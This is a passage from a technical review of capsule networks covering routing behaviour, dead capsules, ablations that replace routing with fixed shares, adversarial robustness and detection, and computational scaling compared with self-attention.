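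They also replaced the routing softmax with a logistic function, which sets each share separately, so the shares no longer have to sum to 1. A nodule can be both round and sharply bounded, so a larger share for one attribute should not force a smaller share for another. With the original softmax, accuracy on malignancy fell from 86.4% to 80.7%.

| Accuracy | HSCNN | X-Caps |
|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 71.9% | 90.4% |
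| Sphericity | 55.2% | 85.4% |
| Margin | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Lobulation | not reported | 70.7% |
| Spiculation | not reported | 75.2% |
| Texture | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| Malignancy | 84.2% | 86.4% |

HSCNN is a three-dimensional CNN that also predicts attributes before malignancy. An ordinary capsule network without attributes reached 77.0% on malignancy, and the best CNN without explanations reached 87.1%. Adding explanations therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here. The comparison of attributes is less certain, for two reasons. LaLonde and colleagues took HSCNN's figures from the HSCNN paper, and they counted their own predictions as correct if they were within one point of the radiologists' score, so a prediction of 3 on the five-point scale was correct for any score from 2 to 4.

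X-Caps has the best check of any of these methods because experts supplied the ground truth. But its capsules are readable because they were trained to match the experts' scores. The attributes are properties of a whole nodule rather than parts of it, and a capsule can support all six at once, so the links do not form a parse tree. The explanation may also be incomplete, because the scores constrain only the lengths of the six capsules' vectors, while the final layer takes in all 96 of their numbers. The diagnosis could therefore depend on information in the vectors' directions that no radiologist scored.

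Later medical networks took the same approach. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) describes Proto-Caps, which adds a store of typical examples for each attribute. The network diagnoses a nodule from the closest stored examples and can show them to the doctor. Its reported accuracy is 93% for the diagnosis and 92% on average for the attributes. Geng, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier deep capsule networks lacked a hierarchy like a parse tree. They tried to restore it in *ParseCaps* (2024), a deeper network for medical images with a new form of routing and layers designed to form such a hierarchy.

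### A test of 121 networks

In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues tested whether a parse tree emerges without such help. They trained 81 architectures on MNIST digits and tested them on affNIST, and they trained 40 on CIFAR-10. All used the 2017 routing and had one to eight routing layers, with 16 to 128 capsules per layer. Five convolutional layers came before the first capsules, so that each primary capsule could respond to the whole image.

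The architecture they described in most detail has four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten digit capsules, with 8 numbers in each capsule and ten routing passes. They trained it ten times, stopping each time at 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits.

To measure how much the links depend on the image, they recorded the share that a capsule sends to each of n possible wholes and calculated the standard deviation σ_i of each share across all images. In what they call perfect routing, the capsule sends everything to one whole at a time and chooses each whole equally often. Every share then has a standard deviation of

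σ* = √((1/n)(1 − 1/n))

The dynamic routing coefficient is the average of σ_i / σ* over the n wholes, where n includes only capsules that are still alive. Multiplying the coefficient by n gives the "expected number of targets."

Suppose a capsule has seven live targets, so σ* is 0.35. If it sends everything to one target in 90% of images and to another in the remaining 10%, the shares for those two targets each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other five have 0. The expected number of targets is (0.3 + 0.3)/0.35 ≈ 1.7. A capsule would score 0 if it always sent everything to the same whole or always divided its output equally, so a low score can mean either a fixed tree or no tree.

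These are the averages over the ten trained networks:

| Layer | Mean length | Active capsules | Dead capsules | Expected targets in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | 0.95 | 16.0 of 16 | 0 | 4.5 of 14.9 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 11.2 of 16 | 1.1 | 1.7 of 7.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 5.6 of 16 | 9.0 | 1.8 of 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 3.5 of 16 | 10.1 | 3.8 of 10 |
| 5 (digits) | 0.15 | 3.1 of 10 | 0 | none |

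Routing is almost static in the middle layers, and Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that an active capsule's route is mostly predetermined. Only the last routing step varies much more, which they attribute to the labels. Routing varied even less on CIFAR-10, where the two middle steps in a network with 32 capsules per layer had 1.4 and 1.6 expected targets.

Static routing alone does not rule out a parse tree, because a part that occurs in only one kind of whole, as noses occur in faces, should have a static link to it. The first layer provides stronger evidence against one. All 16 primary capsules were active for every image, with vectors close to the maximum length, so they cannot represent parts that some digits have and others lack. The activity of the middle layers varies somewhat, but the trained capsule networks come close to having the single fixed tree that Hinton, Ghahramani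 and Teh had criticised in older models.

By the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were dead, with lengths close to zero for all images. About six were alive, and three or four were active for a typical image, fewer than the ten classes. Mitterreiter and colleagues infer that the tree cannot carry separate information for each class, which is slightly too strong because different combinations of six capsules could still distinguish ten digits. But since the networks classified 99.2% of ordinary digits correctly, much of the information probably lies in the directions of the vectors, where a person looking for active nodes would not see it.

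They also tested whether a capsule's length stays the same when the viewpoint changes. They rotated, sheared, scaled and shifted the digits, and compared each capsule's lengths before and after with

(v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

where v₁ lists the lengths for the original images and v₂ those for the transformed ones. The result should be 1 if the transformation changes only the directions. It fell in every intermediate layer, for every kind of transformation, and fell further as the transformation grew stronger. The primary capsules already had the problem, so Mitterreiter and colleagues suspect that capsules need better parts to begin with. Smith and colleagues had reached the same diagnosis for generative capsules, whose templates switched when digits rotated.

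The original 2017 network also failed this test, but partly because of its design. Each of its primary capsules covers one patch of the image, and Sabour and colleagues intended low-level positions to be place-coded, so when a stroke moves to another patch, one capsule should turn off and another should turn on. This explanation does not apply to the newer networks, in which every primary capsule covers the whole image.

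### Why a dead capsule stays dead

Mitterreiter and colleagues explain the dead capsules with the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. If a capsule i in a middle layer has output u_i, its vote for whole j is û_ij = W_ij u_i. Let δ_ij be the gradient of the loss L with respect to this vote. By the chain rule, the gradients for the capsule's outgoing matrix and for its output are

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_ij u_iᵀ

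∂L/∂u_i = Σ_j W_ijᵀ δ_ij

The gradient of each matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient of the output is proportional to the matrices. For example, with single numbers in place of vectors and matrices, if δ is 1, the output is 0.8 and the weight is 0.5, then the weight's gradient is 0.8 and the output's is 0.5. If the output and the weight have both shrunk to 0.001, both gradients are also 0.001. If both are exactly zero, their gradients are zero and neither can change. The incoming matrices cannot reactivate the capsule either, because their gradients are multiplied by ∂L/∂u_i, which is also zero.

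A capsule with a short output but large outgoing matrices could still recover, because its output would have a large gradient. The argument shows that a capsule is trapped once both are small, but not why both become small. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, may contribute, because a silent capsule's outgoing matrices have no gradient to counteract the pull.

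Routing probably makes this worse. A whole with a short output has almost no agreement with any part, so it loses shares to other wholes on each pass. Suppose that a part divides its output between a whole with near-zero output and another whose agreement with the part is 0.5 on every pass. Over ten passes, the shares are updated nine times, and the first whole's share falls from 0.5 to 1/(1 + e^4.5) ≈ 0.011. The gradient that reaches the matrix between the part and that whole shrinks in proportion to this share. Mitterreiter and colleagues found that ten passes worked best, whereas Sabour and colleagues used three, so a whole with an early lead had more passes in which to gain share in Mitterreiter and colleagues' networks.

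The squashing function alone can also trap a capsule near zero. When the total s is small, the 2017 function outputs roughly ‖s‖s, whose slope approaches zero as s does. Mitterreiter and colleagues used a function whose output has length 1 − e^(−‖s‖) and whose slope near zero is about 1, but many capsules still died.

The digit capsules avoid this because the margin loss acts on them directly. If the correct digit's vector has length ℓ below 0.9, the gradient with respect to that vector has magnitude 2(0.9 − ℓ). An inactive digit capsule, with a length close to zero, therefore gets the largest gradient, about 1.8. The middle layers have no such direct loss.

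The training records are consistent with this account. Once a capsule's length reached zero, it stayed at zero. The gradients of the matrices leading into and out of that capsule approached zero, while those between live capsules did not. In the best affNIST network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth layer were dead. Mitterreiter and colleagues note that self-attention in transformers does not have this problem because its units do not compete for their inputs.

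### Specialisation without labels

Five years earlier, Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo had predicted problems for deep capsule networks in *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better* (2018). They removed the 2017 network's margin loss and decoder mask, which both depend on labels, and trained the network only to reconstruct its input.

The reconstructions were good, but every capsule contributed a little to every image. Decoding one capsule alone did not produce a recognisable piece of a digit, and leaving one out changed little. The coupling coefficients became similar, so the routing no longer selected anything. The numbers in a capsule also no longer controlled properties such as slant. Rawlinson and colleagues reasoned that the labels' influence would fade within a few layers, so the lower layers of a deep network would degenerate in the same way even with labels at the top.

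They restored specialisation by limiting how many capsules were strongly active for each image and varying which ones were. For each image, they ranked 16 capsules by how much support each received from the routing, and multiplied the output of the capsule in place r, counting from 0, by e^(−12r/15). The top capsule kept its full output, the second kept 45% and the third 20%. With this step alone, a few capsules ranked first every time. To prevent this, they also raised the support of capsules that rarely ranked first and lowered the support of those that often did, aiming for each to rank first in 4% to 10% of images.

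With these changes, single numbers again controlled visible properties such as stroke width and skew, but the capsules did not correspond to digit classes. Changing one number could turn a 3 into a 5 or a 6 into a 2, which is reasonable for a network that has learned only what digits look like.

To test whether the capsules also coped better with distorted digits, Rawlinson and colleagues trained a separate classifier on their outputs. It reached 90.1% on affNIST, compared with 60.6% for the version without forced turns and 79% for the supervised network of 2017. But the classifier had learned from labelled affNIST images, which the 2017 network had never seen. When it learned only from ordinary digits, its accuracy on affNIST was 17.0%. The capsules' outputs still distinguished the transformed digits from one another, but represented them differently from the ordinary ones.

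Capsules in other networks did specialise without labels. *3D Point Capsule Networks* (2018) describes an autoencoder for objects given as clouds of points, in which each capsule concentrated on one local region of the shape. When a simple layer replaced the routing, the capsules spread out over the whole object and reconstruction got worse, which is direct evidence that routing can produce specialised capsules. But the evidence consists of pictures of ten randomly selected capsules, and the regions did not always match the parts people had marked. *Training capsules as a routing-weighted product of expert neurons* (2019) trained 20 capsules without labels by another method, and images sampled from each capsule showed that it had learned a specific object.

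Dead capsules also occur in networks that learn without labels. *DPR-CAE* (2021), a capsule autoencoder, had dead capsules when trained without one of its loss penalties. Kosiorek and colleagues likewise needed an extra loss to spread activity over their object capsules. In all these cases, routing alone was not enough to keep the capsules in use.

### Making the tree sharper

Renzulli and colleagues looked at the original 2017 architecture, which has 1,152 parts and no middle layers. They rounded the coupling coefficients to a few levels, using the smallest number of levels that did not reduce accuracy. For each image, they listed the rounded shares that all the parts sent to the predicted digit, and treated each distinct list as one parse tree. If P(t | j) is the fraction of images assigned to digit j that have tree t, the entropy for that digit is

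H_j = −Σ_t P(t | j) log₂ P(t | j)

A digit with eight equally common trees has an entropy of 3. If 1,000 images of a digit each had their own tree, the entropy would be almost 10.

A fully trained network had an average entropy of 9.41. It produced 8,147 different trees for the 10,000 MNIST test images, including 974 for the digit 0, so nearly every 0 had its own tree. People cannot learn much from that many trees. After one round of training, the entropy was only 1.83, but that network was less accurate and nearly all its shares were still close to a tenth. With a single routing pass, the entropy is exactly zero and there is effectively no tree.

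These results may still be compatible with the static routing that Mitterreiter and colleagues found, because the measures differ. A list of 1,152 shares counts as a new tree if a single share crosses a rounding boundary, so thousands of distinct lists may be small variations on one vague pattern.

Renzulli and colleagues attribute the disorder to the loss, which requires only that the correct digit's vector be long and the others short. Many arrangements of shares meet this requirement, and training does not push the network towards an orderly one. Their solution, routing entropy minimisation, removes weights from the network during training. If a part's vote for a digit is exactly zero for every image, the vote's agreement with the digit is always zero too, and the share fluctuates less. They report lower entropy without a loss of accuracy, and could even generate static trees. *Hierarchical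 Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* extends the measure to networks with several capsule layers by rounding the shares in every layer and calculating the entropy at the last one.

Renzulli and colleagues aim for a small set of stable trees, which is close to what Mitterreiter and colleagues count as failure. A few trees are easier to read than many, and each might represent a real way of writing a digit. But low entropy cannot establish this, because a network that gave every 7 the same arbitrary tree would score perfectly. One also has to know whether the parts mean anything.

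Venkataraman, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning*, came closer to testing this. They also minimised an entropy, but theirs measures how evenly a part divides its output among possible parents in a single image, so it is low when each part has one clear parent. They added it to the loss, trained networks to distinguish faces from animals, and then swapped the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth in the test faces. A network that uses the arrangement of the parts should respond less strongly to the altered faces.

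| Network | Entropy of the shares | Activation, intact faces | Activation, rearranged faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | none | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| ResNet-style CNN | none | 0.632 | 0.592 |
| Capsules, equal shares | 5.0 | 0.729 | 0.719 |
| Capsules, ordinary routing | 2.09 | 0.730 | 0.679 |
| Capsules, entropy loss weighted 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.714 | 0.391 |
| Capsules, entropy loss weighted 0.8 | 0.0002 | 0.725 | 0.484 |

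All these networks classified at least 96% of the ordinary test images correctly, so accuracy on them would not have revealed the difference. The rearrangement had no effect on the plain CNN. It affected capsules with ordinary routing only slightly more than it affected the ResNet-style CNN, and the large drops occurred only with the entropy loss. This is the best evidence that a sharper tree is related to the arrangement of parts.

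However, the network with the lowest entropy reacted less than the one with an entropy of 0.012, which was also the least accurate of the group and varied most between runs. Moving and resizing pieces of a face also leaves visible seams, which may have caused some of the drop. The entropy loss rewards a part for having one clear parent in each image, even if that parent is always the same.

### How far the negative result reaches

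Mitterreiter and colleagues limited their claim to the 2017 design, but expect similar problems in the many other networks that route with a softmax. The evidence is strongest for networks with several routing layers, whereas the 2017 network has no middle layers in which capsules could die. In their best affNIST network with one routing layer, no capsule died and each primary capsule had 3.1 expected targets out of ten. This network had the same problem with its parts as the deeper ones, since all its primary capsules were active for every image, but its links did depend on the image.

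The question is more open for EM routing. Presence does not depend on the length of a vector, so the gradient argument does not carry over directly. The designers of EM routing chose their loss partly to avoid dead capsules, which suggests they had seen some. In the inverted attention of Tsai and colleagues, layer normalisation keeps every pose from shrinking to zero, so a capsule cannot die in the sense that Mitterreiter and colleagues defined, though it could still be useless.

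Generative capsule networks are further from containing readable parse trees. Kosiorek and colleagues use no routing loop. They gave their network 24 object capsules for the ten MNIST digits so that one digit could have several forms, so what each capsule represents has to be worked out after training. The similar model by Smith and colleagues failed the viewpoint test, though for a different reason. Sun and colleagues' network, Canonical Capsules, found stable parts, but only on one level, so it has no deeper hierarchy to read.

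## What happens when the routing is removed

Mitterreiter and colleagues found that the links in deep capsule networks hardly change from one image to the next. If so, a network with fixed links should do about as well. Several groups have tested this by keeping the capsules and vote matrices but replacing the routing with something trivial, such as giving every part-whole pair an equal share.

### Equal and random shares

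Paik and colleagues ran this control on five algorithms: the 2017 loop, EM routing, Wang and Liu's variant, a "group equivariant" routing that measures agreement by distance, and an attention routing from work on answering questions about images. Each one ran on top of ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN, with its classification layer removed. For the random control, they drew every link strength from between 0.8 and 1.2, afresh on each pass. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs:

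| Algorithm | Equal shares | Random shares | 2 passes | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 loop | 90.9% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| EM routing | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Wang and Liu's variant | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Group equivariant | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Attention | 93.2% | 93.1% | 83.2% | 70.3% | 42.6% |

Only the group equivariant routing ever beat both of its controls, by 0.15 points, when its runs varied by about 0.8.

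Routing also failed to help with changes of viewpoint, where it should have helped most. On smallNORB, no algorithm beat both controls. Paik and colleagues also trained on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested on digits rotated by any angle. The 2017 loop got 59.1% right with three passes and 61.7% with equal shares, while EM routing got 52.3% and 60.4%. A perfect score was impossible on this test because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. On digits moved away from the centre, the 2017 loop got 96.4% with three passes and 99.0% with equal shares.

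They then trained networks with routing and switched it off only for the test. Without routing, accuracy on smallNORB rose from 91.1% to 91.4% for the 2017 loop and from 91.2% to 91.6% for EM routing, so these networks evidently did not depend on the routing they were trained with. In a separate network trained briefly on MNIST, the digit with the largest activation before routing usually received the largest shares after it, which means the votes had usually determined the answer before routing began. Regrouping the neurons into arbitrary capsules did not visibly harm learning either, which casts doubt on the idea that a capsule's numbers jointly describe one entity.

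The ResNet is the weak point of these experiments, because a 34-layer CNN can classify CIFAR-10 by itself and leaves the capsules little to do. For three of the five algorithms, including the 2017 loop, Paik and colleagues also averaged each ResNet channel over the whole image before forming capsules, which discards most of the information about where the parts are. They also tried a two-layer feature extractor and stacks of two to five capsule layers, and saw no improvement, but gave no figures. Their smallNORB accuracies of about 91% are far below the 98.2% that Hinton and colleagues reached with EM routing, in a network that did much worse with a single routing pass. Routing added nothing to a strong feature extractor, but I don't think this refutes the original EM result.

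### Absorbing the shares into the matrices

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, kept the shallow 2017 architecture, so the objection about the ResNet does not apply to them. They also had an argument for why routing might be redundant. The total input to a whole is

s_j = Σ_i c_ij W_ij u_i = Σ_i W′_ij u_i, where W′_ij = c_ij W_ij

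If a part should contribute little to some whole, training can shrink the matrix between them, and no separate share is necessary.

This works only if c_ij is the same for every image. A stroke that belongs to an 8 in one image and a 0 in another needs different values of c_ij in each, and a single fixed matrix can't provide both. The algebra therefore shows that a fixed tree is redundant, but it doesn't settle whether a changing tree is. If the trees in trained networks barely change, though, the argument applies to most of what routing does in practice.

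Gu and Tresp trained the network with ordinary routing, with shares that it learned once and then used for every image, and with equal shares. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Shares | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 99.41% | 92.12% | 91.32% | 74.64% |
| Learned constants | 99.55% | 92.58% | 92.37% | 76.43% |
| Equal | 99.54% | 92.53% | 92.15% | 76.28% |

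The differences were small, but routing performed worst on all four datasets. Without routing, changing one of a capsule's numbers still altered a recognizable property of the digit, such as its rotation or stroke thickness, and the decoder's reconstructions were slightly more accurate.

The network with equal shares reached 81.8% on affNIST, where the 2017 paper had reported 79% for capsules and 66% for a CNN. The original capsule network's advantage over that CNN therefore didn't come from the routing.

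### Sharing the matrices

Gu and Tresp looked to the matrices for the cause of the remaining weakness. The 2017 network does not share matrices across positions, so rotating a digit moves its strokes to positions whose matrices may never have been trained on anything similar. They made all the primary capsules use the same matrix for a given digit. Accuracy on affNIST rose to 93.2% without routing and to 89.0% with it.

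With one matrix W_j per digit and equal shares of a tenth, the total becomes

s_j = (1/10) Σ_i W_j u_i = (1/10) W_j Σ_i u_i

The network adds up all the parts first and applies the matrix once, so the sum does not depend on where any part was. If a hook and a bar swap places and their capsules' outputs are otherwise unchanged, the total and the answer stay the same. The network preserves geometry only within the 17 × 17 patch that feeds each primary capsule.

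This is global average pooling, as two of the same researchers and a colleague later pointed out, and capsules were supposed to replace pooling. If a network that ignores the arrangement of its parts does so well on affNIST, the benchmark mainly rewards tolerance to displaced strokes, and a good score is poor evidence that a network has learned how parts form a whole.

### One component at a time

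In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) identified five differences between the 2017 network and an ordinary CNN: the vote matrices, routing, squashing function, margin loss and reconstruction loss. They changed one at a time and averaged the results over five runs. They started from the network with shared matrices and no routing for affNIST (93.55%), and from the original design for overlapping digits (93.26%).

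| Component | affNIST, with | affNIST, without | Overlapping digits, with | Overlapping digits, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 90.07% | 93.55% | 93.26% | 90.07% |
| Separate matrix for each part | 80.49% | 93.55% | 93.26% | 86.44% |
| Squashing | 93.55% | 80.42% | 93.26% | 87.24% |
| Reconstruction loss | 93.55% | 93.49% | 93.26% | 90.17% |
| Margin loss instead of cross-entropy | 93.55% | 94.67% | 93.26% | 91.19% |

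Routing and separate matrices hurt performance on affNIST but improve it on overlapping digits. This is plausibly because averaging over positions does no harm when there is one digit but mixes the strokes together when there are two.

The gain of 3.2 points on overlapping digits is the best result for routing in these experiments, and it agrees with the 2.3 points that Sabour and colleagues found. Gu and Tresp had reported the opposite two years before these experiments, 95.49% without routing and 95% with it. The 2021 comparison is cleaner, because their figure for routing may come from the 2017 paper, as their affNIST figure did, in which case the two networks did not train under identical conditions.

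Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to capacity, the range of functions a network can fit. Accuracy on the training images rose too, from 90.28% to 94.03%, but explaining away would also make those images easier to fit, so the rise doesn't show which of the two caused the gain. A CNN with fully connected layers, large detectors and a similar number of weights reached 97.11% on this task, compared with 95.18% for the capsule network, which is a stronger point against routing. So if separating overlapping digits requires explaining away, ordinary layers can learn to do it.

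They also found a simple CNN that beats the capsule network on affNIST. It has the same two convolutional layers, then global average pooling and one output layer. Stopped at the same accuracy on ordinary digits, it got 94.1% right with 5.3 million weights, while the capsule network got 79% with 13.5 million. The CNN in the 2017 comparison had no such pooling, and its detectors were 5 × 5 pixels to the capsule network's 9 × 9. Accuracy on affNIST depends a lot on that size:

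| Detector size | Capsule network | CNN of 2017 | CNN with average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 61.4% | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 70.3% | 66.1% | 91.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 79.1% | not reported | 94.1% |
| 11 × 11 | 86.8% | not reported | 90.6% |

With 5 × 5 detectors in both networks, the original gap of 13 points shrinks to about 4. Gu and colleagues attribute the whole gap to detector size, which slightly overstates its effect. Enlarging the old CNN's detectors to 7 × 7 raised its accuracy only to about 67%, while the capsule network reached 75.8% at that size. The pooling matters more, since the CNN that has it scores highest at every detector size.

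In their last experiment, they transformed a digit step by step, for example by rotating it, and measured how unevenly the resulting variation was spread over the capsule's 16 readable numbers. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform spread, so it is 0 if all the numbers vary equally and ln 16 ≈ 2.77 if only one varies. For vertical shifts, the capsule network scored 0.046 with routing and 0.319 without. For rotation, the scores were 0.003 and 0.033. Routing lowered the score for all six transformations, but even the scores without routing were far below what one number per property would give.

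### A record on MNIST

Byerly, Kalganova and Dear (2020), in *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, went further by also simplifying the votes. Their network multiplies each number in a part's vector by its own weight instead of applying a matrix. This can stretch or shrink the numbers but cannot mix them, so a vote cannot rotate a pair of coordinates. Three sets of these capsules take their input after three, six and nine convolutional layers, and the network adds up their classifications.

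Byerly and colleagues' best single network got 99.83% of MNIST right, compared with 99.75% for the 2017 network, and their best ensemble got 99.87%. Both figures overstate how well the method works. The single network was the best of 96 similar networks, which averaged about 99.77%. They chose the ensemble by scoring every possible combination of 32 trained networks on the test images, which is over four billion combinations per configuration.

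The study did not include a version with routing, so the result shows only that a network can match the 2017 accuracy without it. The result is also weak evidence for capsules, because replacing them with a fully connected layer lowered the average accuracy only from 99.774% to 99.755%, or about two digits in 10,000. All 96 networks agreed on 9,912 of the test digits, and the remaining 88 are too few to show much about either design.

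### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an image altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Resisting such images is different from coping with new viewpoints, because the alteration exploits the particular network and need not match any movement of the object.

Hinton and colleagues reported in 2018 that their EM routing network resisted simple adversarial attacks better than a CNN. In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Michels, Uelwer and colleagues tried four attacks on capsule networks trained on different datasets and found the networks as easy to fool as CNNs.

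Other work tried to detect the altered images instead of classifying them correctly. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) does this with the decoder, which redraws the image from the winning capsule alone. If the network mistakes an altered 4 for a 9, the redrawn image should look like a 9. The system flags the input if the redrawn image differs too much from it. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold for this difference so that the system also flags 5% of unaltered validation images.

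They compared a 2017-style capsule network with two CNNs of the same size. One CNN's decoder received only the units assigned to the predicted class, as in a capsule network, and the other's received the whole layer. The attacks on MNIST here needed only to cause some wrong answer:

| Network | Fooled, simplest attack | Fooled, strongest attack | Fooled and undetected, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
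| Capsule network | 11% | 100% | 19% |
| CNN, decoder for predicted class | 85% | 100% | 28% |
| CNN, decoder for whole layer | 64% | 100% | 63% |

The first two columns reconcile the earlier claims, since capsules resist the simplest attack but not a better one. In the last column, most of the improvement comes from restricting the decoder to one class, which a CNN can do too. Routing might account for some of the remaining 9 points, but so might squashing or the margin loss. Qin and colleagues did not test a capsule network without it, so their results don't isolate the effect of routing.

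The tests also covered ordinary damage to images. When the contrast was changed, the capsule network misclassified 92% of digits, more than either CNN (72% and 73%), but it flagged nearly all of its mistakes, while the CNNs failed to flag mistakes on 33% and 49% of the images. Detection worked less well on photographs of house numbers, probably because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two colour images look.

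Qin and colleagues found that attacks designed to evade the detector did produce undetected images, but changed the network's answer less often. Many of the successful images had also begun to resemble the wrong class, so a person might misread them too. The researchers took this as a sign that capsules rely on features closer to the ones people use. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) introduced the first attack designed specifically for capsule networks. Gu and colleagues reported that it lowered accuracy further and got more images past the detector. They concluded that nobody could say firmly how robust capsules are while attacks and defences were still overtaking each other.

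### Agreement as a principle

Defenders of routing can reply that these experiments count against particular algorithms, tested on small images, and not against the principle of agreement. The critics partly accept this. Paik and colleagues called for a better routing algorithm, and Gu and Tresp asked what routing is good for without claiming that it is useless.

Venkataraman and colleagues argued in response to both papers that accuracy is the wrong measure, because a network can classify well without representing how the parts fit together. Removing the routing had the effect the theory predicts in their test with rearranged faces, as it did with overlapping digits. In one of their two capsule architectures, rearranging a face lowered the response by 0.084 with ordinary routing and by only 0.013 with equal shares. A CNN designed to handle rotated inputs barely reacted (0.001). The gap was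 smaller in the other capsule architecture, which reacted only slightly more than their ResNet-style CNN. That CNN has no routing, so routing is not the only way to become sensitive to arrangement.

Some results from other algorithms also support routing. The inverted attention of Tsai and colleagues became more accurate on CIFAR-10 with more passes, whereas all five algorithms that Paik and colleagues tested on that dataset did worse with ten passes than with two or three. *RobCaps* (2023) reports benefits of capsules on transformed versions of CIFAR-10 and of a traffic-sign dataset, where a deep capsule network did much better than a shallow one. But a deeper network can improve for reasons unrelated to agreement. In 2022, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues still credited dynamic routing with helping networks separate overlapping objects and generalise to new viewpoints. The ablations give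 the first claim some support and count against the second, at least for the 2017 loop.

The reply is empty if every algorithm that fails is dismissed as the wrong one. To support it, a routing algorithm would have to beat both equal shares and learned constant shares in the same network, with equal effort spent tuning each. The comparison should include a CNN with average pooling and large detectors, since the weak 2017 baseline caused much of the confusion. The task would have to depend on how parts are arranged, which affNIST mostly does not. Scenes of several overlapping objects built from the same parts would be suitable, as would rearranged objects without the visible seams of the face experiment.

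A further control would test agreement itself by giving each image, after training, the shares that routing had computed for a different image of the same class. If accuracy stayed the same, the network would be using at most a typical tree for each class. A clear drop would mean that the network uses information in the links found for that particular image, which none of these experiments has shown yet.

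## Why capsule networks did not scale

Most of the networks in these experiments sort small images into about ten classes. Each part casts a separate vote for every whole it might belong to, so the number of votes is the number of parts multiplied by the number of possible wholes. This number grows very quickly with larger images, which contain more parts, and larger datasets, which contain more kinds of whole.

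### The cost of voting

The published layer sizes are enough to calculate how quickly. In the 2017 network, 1,152 primary capsules of 8 numbers vote for 10 digit capsules of 16 numbers, so the routing layer has

1,152 × 10 × 8 × 16 = 1,474,560 weights.

Suppose someone applied the same two convolutional layers to images of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first layer would produce a 216 × 216 grid and the second a 104 × 104 grid. With 32 capsules at each point, that makes 346,112 primary capsules, and the routing layer would need

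346,112 × 1,000 × 8 × 16 ≈ 44.3 billion weights,

or 30,000 times as many as before. At four bytes each, they would fill 177 gigabytes.

Building the network this way would be impractical. Sharing the matrices across positions, as EM routing does, would cut the weights to 32 × 1,000 × 8 × 16, or about 4.1 million, but the network would still have to compute 346 million votes for each image. At 16 numbers per vote, they would take up 22 gigabytes.

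More convolutional layers could shrink the grid first. A 7 × 7 grid would have 1,568 primary capsules, and their votes would take up 100 megabytes per image. That is manageable, but the capsules would then come after a deep CNN that had already done most of the recognition.

In *Using dynamic routing to extract intermediate features for developing scalable capsule networks* (2019), Mandal and colleagues measured how the computing resources needed for training grow with the number of classes. They trained the 2017 design on handwritten Bangla digits and characters, using a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. The times in the last column are calculated from their figures for a full round of training at the largest batch size (the number of images processed at once) that the card could handle.

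| Classes | Memory for one image | Largest batch | Training time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 719 MB | 432 | 2.9 ms |
| 50 | 1,001 MB | 70 | 10 ms |
| 199 | 2,057 MB | 16 | 36 ms |

Each additional class took about 7 megabytes. At that rate, 1,000 classes would need 7.7 gigabytes for a single small image.

Mandal and colleagues avoided this problem by routing to a few "feature capsules" and using an ordinary fully connected layer for classification. With six such capsules, a round of training on the 199 classes took 60 seconds instead of 1,207, and accuracy rose from 79.3% to 87.4%. They attribute the original network's lower accuracy to overfitting. Their change removes the class capsules, which were the only capsules in the 2017 network with a known meaning.

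### Votes and self-attention

Transformers also compare many vectors with each other. In self-attention, each vector produces a query, a key and a value. The scalar product of one vector's query and another's key determines how much of the second vector's value the first one takes in.

The table compares the two computations, counting only the multiplications in matrix and scalar products. There are n parts and m wholes, each vector has d numbers, and routing takes r passes. Self-attention has n vectors that all attend to each other. The examples use n = m = 1,000, d = 16 and r = 3.

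| | Routing of 2017 | Example | Self-attention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | nmd² | 256 million | 3d² | 768 |
| Multiplications to prepare the vectors | nmd² | 256 million | 3nd² | 0.8 million |
| Multiplications to match and combine them | 2rnmd | 96 million | 2n²d | 32 million |
| Numbers to store | nmd + nm | 17 million | 3nd + n² | 1 million |

The compute needed for capsule voting and for self-attention grows with the number of pairs, so self-attention is also demanding. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, mentions self-attention's quadratic growth in compute in a retrospective on capsules, along with later refinements that reduced it. But self-attention computes only a single number as the score for each pair, while a capsule network computes a vector as the vote, which takes its own matrix multiplication.

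In self-attention, each vector provides the same value to every position that attends to it. A capsule has to make a different prediction for each possible whole, because a mouth has one position relative to a face and another relative to a whole person. Most of the computing resources in the example therefore go to the part-whole transformation, the central idea of the design, and would still be needed if the routing loop took no computation. The 4 × 4 matrices of EM routing reduce the multiplications per vote from 256 to 64, but each vote still takes up 16 numbers.

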